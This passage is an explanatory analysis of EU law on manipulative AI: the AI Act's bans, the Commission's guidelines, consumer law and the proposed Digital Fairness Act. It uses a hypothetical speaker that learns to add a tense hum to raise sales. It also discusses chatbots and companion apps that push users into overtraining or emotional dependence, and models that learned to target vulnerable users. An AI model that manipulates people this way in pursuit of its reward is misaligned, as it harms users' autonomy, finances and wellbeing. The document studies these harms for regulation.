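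The Commission reads "purposefully" to include manipulation that nobody planned, such as techniques a system learns from its training data or from pursuing good feedback. The ban also doesn't require anyone to intend the effect on behaviour. The guidelines describe a wellbeing chatbot that its provider meant to encourage exercise. The ban would apply if the chatbot pushed some users into dangerous overtraining and the provider hadn't taken suitable precautions. Merely incidental manipulation isn't covered, as long as the provider has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

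The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. But it also wants them to take a comprehensive view of harm, including indirect harm, to give people a high level of protection. Its guidelines could therefore support either side in a borderline case.

### Lawful persuasion and the music example

According to the European Commission, persuading people means being open about one's aims, giving them accurate information and leaving them able to judge it. A company is persuading customers if it analyses their emotions with their knowledge to give them better support, but manipulating them if it secretly infers their emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The ban on manipulation applies only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely, so overcharging someone by a few euros would probably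 fall outside the ban.

Consent can make even a subliminal technique acceptable. The guidelines allow a language course to use one if the learner knows about it and freely agrees. The same should apply to a driver who asks the car for calming music.

The Commission also discusses an online music platform that infers users' emotions and recommends songs to match their moods, while limiting depressing ones. It concludes that significant harm isn't reasonably likely, because users are only listening to music and the system doesn't otherwise harm them or lead them into depression or anxiety.

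That conclusion depends heavily on the facts the Commission assumed. A platform that kept giving a sad listener more sad songs would be a different matter, and the Commission treats repeated sad videos as a risk in its case against TikTok. The example also involves matching music to the listener's mood, so it doesn't settle whether a system may steer a listener towards a mood that someone else has chosen.

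### A speaker that learns to make people tense

Suppose a company sells a home speaker that takes shopping orders and plays background sound in the evening. The software tries different sounds and learns which lead to the most orders. It ends up adding a low, tense hum beneath the music, although nobody at the company chose this. A household orders something on 10% of evenings with neutral sound and 11% with the hum. The average order is €20.

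The speaker meets the first condition, because the company sells it in the EU. It probably meets the second too, since the hum closely resembles the Commission's example of background audio. The company could argue that the effect was incidental, but that would be hard to maintain if its staff had seen the pattern in the sales figures and left the hum on.

It is less certain whether the hum distorts behaviour. The rise from 10% to 11% is good evidence only if the software assigned the sounds at random, because tense evenings might otherwise have fallen mostly before Christmas. Detecting a rise that small would take about 15,000 evenings of each kind, assuming the evenings are independent. A company with 1,000 speakers could collect that many in a month, but one household never could, so an authority would need the company's records.

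Extra orders also don't prove that the hum impaired anyone's judgement, since cheerful music might raise sales too. The European Commission says an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system may affect one's behaviour. A household that doesn't know what the hum does lacks that understanding. But the impairment must be substantial, and a change on one evening in a hundred may seem minor. Authorities normally consider the average person in the group, but they can look at particular individuals if the manipulation is highly personalised.

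The case would probably depend on whether the harm is significant. The company's average of one extra order in every hundred evenings comes to about 3.65 orders a year, or €73, per household. If every household spends that much extra, the harm is unlikely to be significant. But the average would be the same if 2% of households accounted for all the extra spending. Each of them would then spend an extra €3,650 a year, which could put some of them in debt.

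The number of people affected is relevant, but the Commission also expects the effect on each person to be significant. A company that took €73 from each of a million households, or €73 million in total, might still not break the ban.

Article 5(1)(a) requires the harm to result from distorted behaviour, so a change of mood isn't enough. A hum that makes someone anxious all winter wouldn't meet this condition if they behaved as usual. The behaviour doesn't have to be a purchase. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like use, which could lead to suicidal behaviour.

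| What the speaker does | Distorted decision? | Significant harm? | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays calming music on request | No | No | No |
| Makes someone anxious, with no change in behaviour | No | Possibly, but not through a decision | No |
| Leads every household to spend €73 more a year | Arguably | Unlikely | Probably not |
| Leads a few households into debt | Yes, if the hum impaired their judgement | Yes | Probably |

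Product safety law might help in the second case. According to the guidelines, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products not covered by specific safety rules to be safe in normal use, including for mental health. An authority would still have to show that the hum had made the person ill, rather than something else such as a bad winter.

### Why loneliness doesn't count as a protected vulnerability

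Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique or proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The European Commission explains that these vulnerabilities already reduce people's ability to make such decisions or protect themselves.

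The guidelines' examples of exploiting a vulnerability include a toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous challenges, such as climbing furniture. Another is a system that uses emotion recognition to support mentally disabled people in daily life but manipulates them into buying expensive products that don't work. An alert that tells a drowsy driver to rest doesn't exploit a vulnerability.

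The third category includes people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities. It can also cover temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt. But the Commission excludes loneliness because people in any social or economic group can experience it.

If the speaker learned to play its hum mainly to lonely people, an authority would usually have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which requires proving both the technique and the impaired decision. An exception could apply if a lonely person is also old and has trouble understanding the technology, or has long-term depression that counts as a disability. For the exception to apply, the system would have to exploit that vulnerability, not just happen to affect someone who has it.

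A learning system could find vulnerable people without anyone asking it to, as the models trained by Williams and Carroll did with simulated users. The Commission doesn't automatically treat accidental bias as exploitation, but it does so if the provider knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against people in a vulnerable economic situation, knows that significant harm is likely and doesn't correct the problem.

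### Consumer law and the Digital Services Act

Consumer law would probably be a better tool against the speaker that costs each household €73. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids businesses to mislead consumers, pressure them aggressively or otherwise treat them unfairly. An authority has to show that a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they otherwise wouldn't have, but it doesn't have to prove significant harm or that anyone's behaviour changed.

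The "average consumer" is a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and the test isn't statistical. The company might argue that such a person would notice the hum and ignore it. But in a 2024 judgment cited by the European Commission, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair such a person's decisions. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants the definition to reflect that every consumer may be vulnerable online.

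The directive covers dealings between businesses and consumers, and mainly economic decisions. It wouldn't help an employee whose employer used tense sound to make people work faster. Article 5(1)(a) could, because it protects anyone, if its other conditions were met.

The Digital Services Act adds less for home and car systems. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. A speaker that sells only its maker's own goods probably isn't an online platform, though a marketplace reached through the speaker could be. The article also excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR already covers.

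### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, proposes replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would cover streaming services, shops, social media and games, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026).

*The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from online platforms to every business with an online interface. The wider ban would probably cover the speaker's ordering system, but it is less clear whether background sound is part of an interface.

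Another change in the proposal could matter more for mood steering because it would treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, describe this as a clarification of how authorities already interpret the law. A music service that kept people listening by lowering their mood could then be distorting a commercial decision even if they bought nothing.

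The proposal also changes the test for vulnerability, and its critics and supporters disagree about whether this helps. Besides age, disability and credulity, the new test includes misfortunes or circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. The new test might cover a recently bereaved person, but probably not someone who feels lonely one evening.

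The proposal would mainly require an off switch for addictive features, including autoplay and some interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt businesses and consumers' experience. An off switch would help little against the speaker's hum, because people would have no reason to use the switch unless they knew what the hum was doing.

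Another omission is a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The Commission's preferred policy option included one, but according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the article on personalised advertising does not. That article protects minors and restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health information. An advertiser that used emotion sensing to target adults when they sounded miserable could still break the general rules on unfair practices, but this would be harder to prove without a specific ban.

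Children may get more specific protection. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that the proposed KIDS Act would require providers of AI companions that minors can access to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence. The rule would also cover general chatbots. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time.

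Neither proposal is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can still change the Digital Fairness Act. A year before the proposal was published, the law firm Goodwin (2025) estimated that the act could enter into force by late 2027. The proposal allows another 12 months before the rules apply, so companies may not have to follow them until late 2028.

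### Fines and enforcement so far

A company that breaks the ban in Article 5(1)(a) or (b) faces a fine of up to €35 million, or up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them.

No public case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) seems to have emerged by early December 2026, nearly two years after the bans took effect. The Commission's early enforcement has concerned other parts of the Act. In August 2026, it gained powers over general-purpose AI models, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 1 September, it asked more than 30 AI companies about safety, security and copyright, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement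 test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) concerns incidents at AI laboratories rather than manipulation of consumers.

Consumer authorities are more active. The law firm A&L Goodbody reports that cross-border investigations have increased every year, and that Ireland has recently prosecuted businesses over pricing. Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for unfair practices in some cross-border cases.

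### Is the harm threshold too high?

The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold for both bans as high and some of the conditions as highly subjective. With the speaker, for example, a company could stay below the threshold by taking a little from each of many people. Psychological harm is even harder to prove, because it can build up slowly and have many causes.

The DSA Observatory (2026) has published a proposal to treat exploiting people's vulnerability online as a breach of the care that consumer law expects from a business. This would make it easier to act against companies that do so, because an authority could look at what the company did without first having to find someone it had seriously harmed.

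The main argument for a high threshold is that ordinary design, such as cabin lighting, also affects mood. Without a harm condition, designers could face fines of 7% of turnover for everyday choices. The AI Act's recitals also protect common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising. Goodwin notes a related objection to the Digital Fairness Act, that it could duplicate existing rules instead of simplifying enforcement.

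A high threshold for the largest fines is reasonable if other laws deal with lesser harm. Consumer law can do this when a business manipulates people into spending money, but it is much less suited to a system that leaves people anxious or gloomy without affecting what they buy or how long they use it.

The EU can ban an AI practice without setting a harm threshold. On 2 December 2026, bans took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the provision on explicit images, which requires consent but no proof of significant harm. This works because an authority can see what an image shows, but it can't tell by listening whether a hum is manipulative, since the same sound could be part of a film score. A ban on mood manipulation without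 a harm threshold would need another test, such as whether the company rewarded its software for sales while letting it control the sound.
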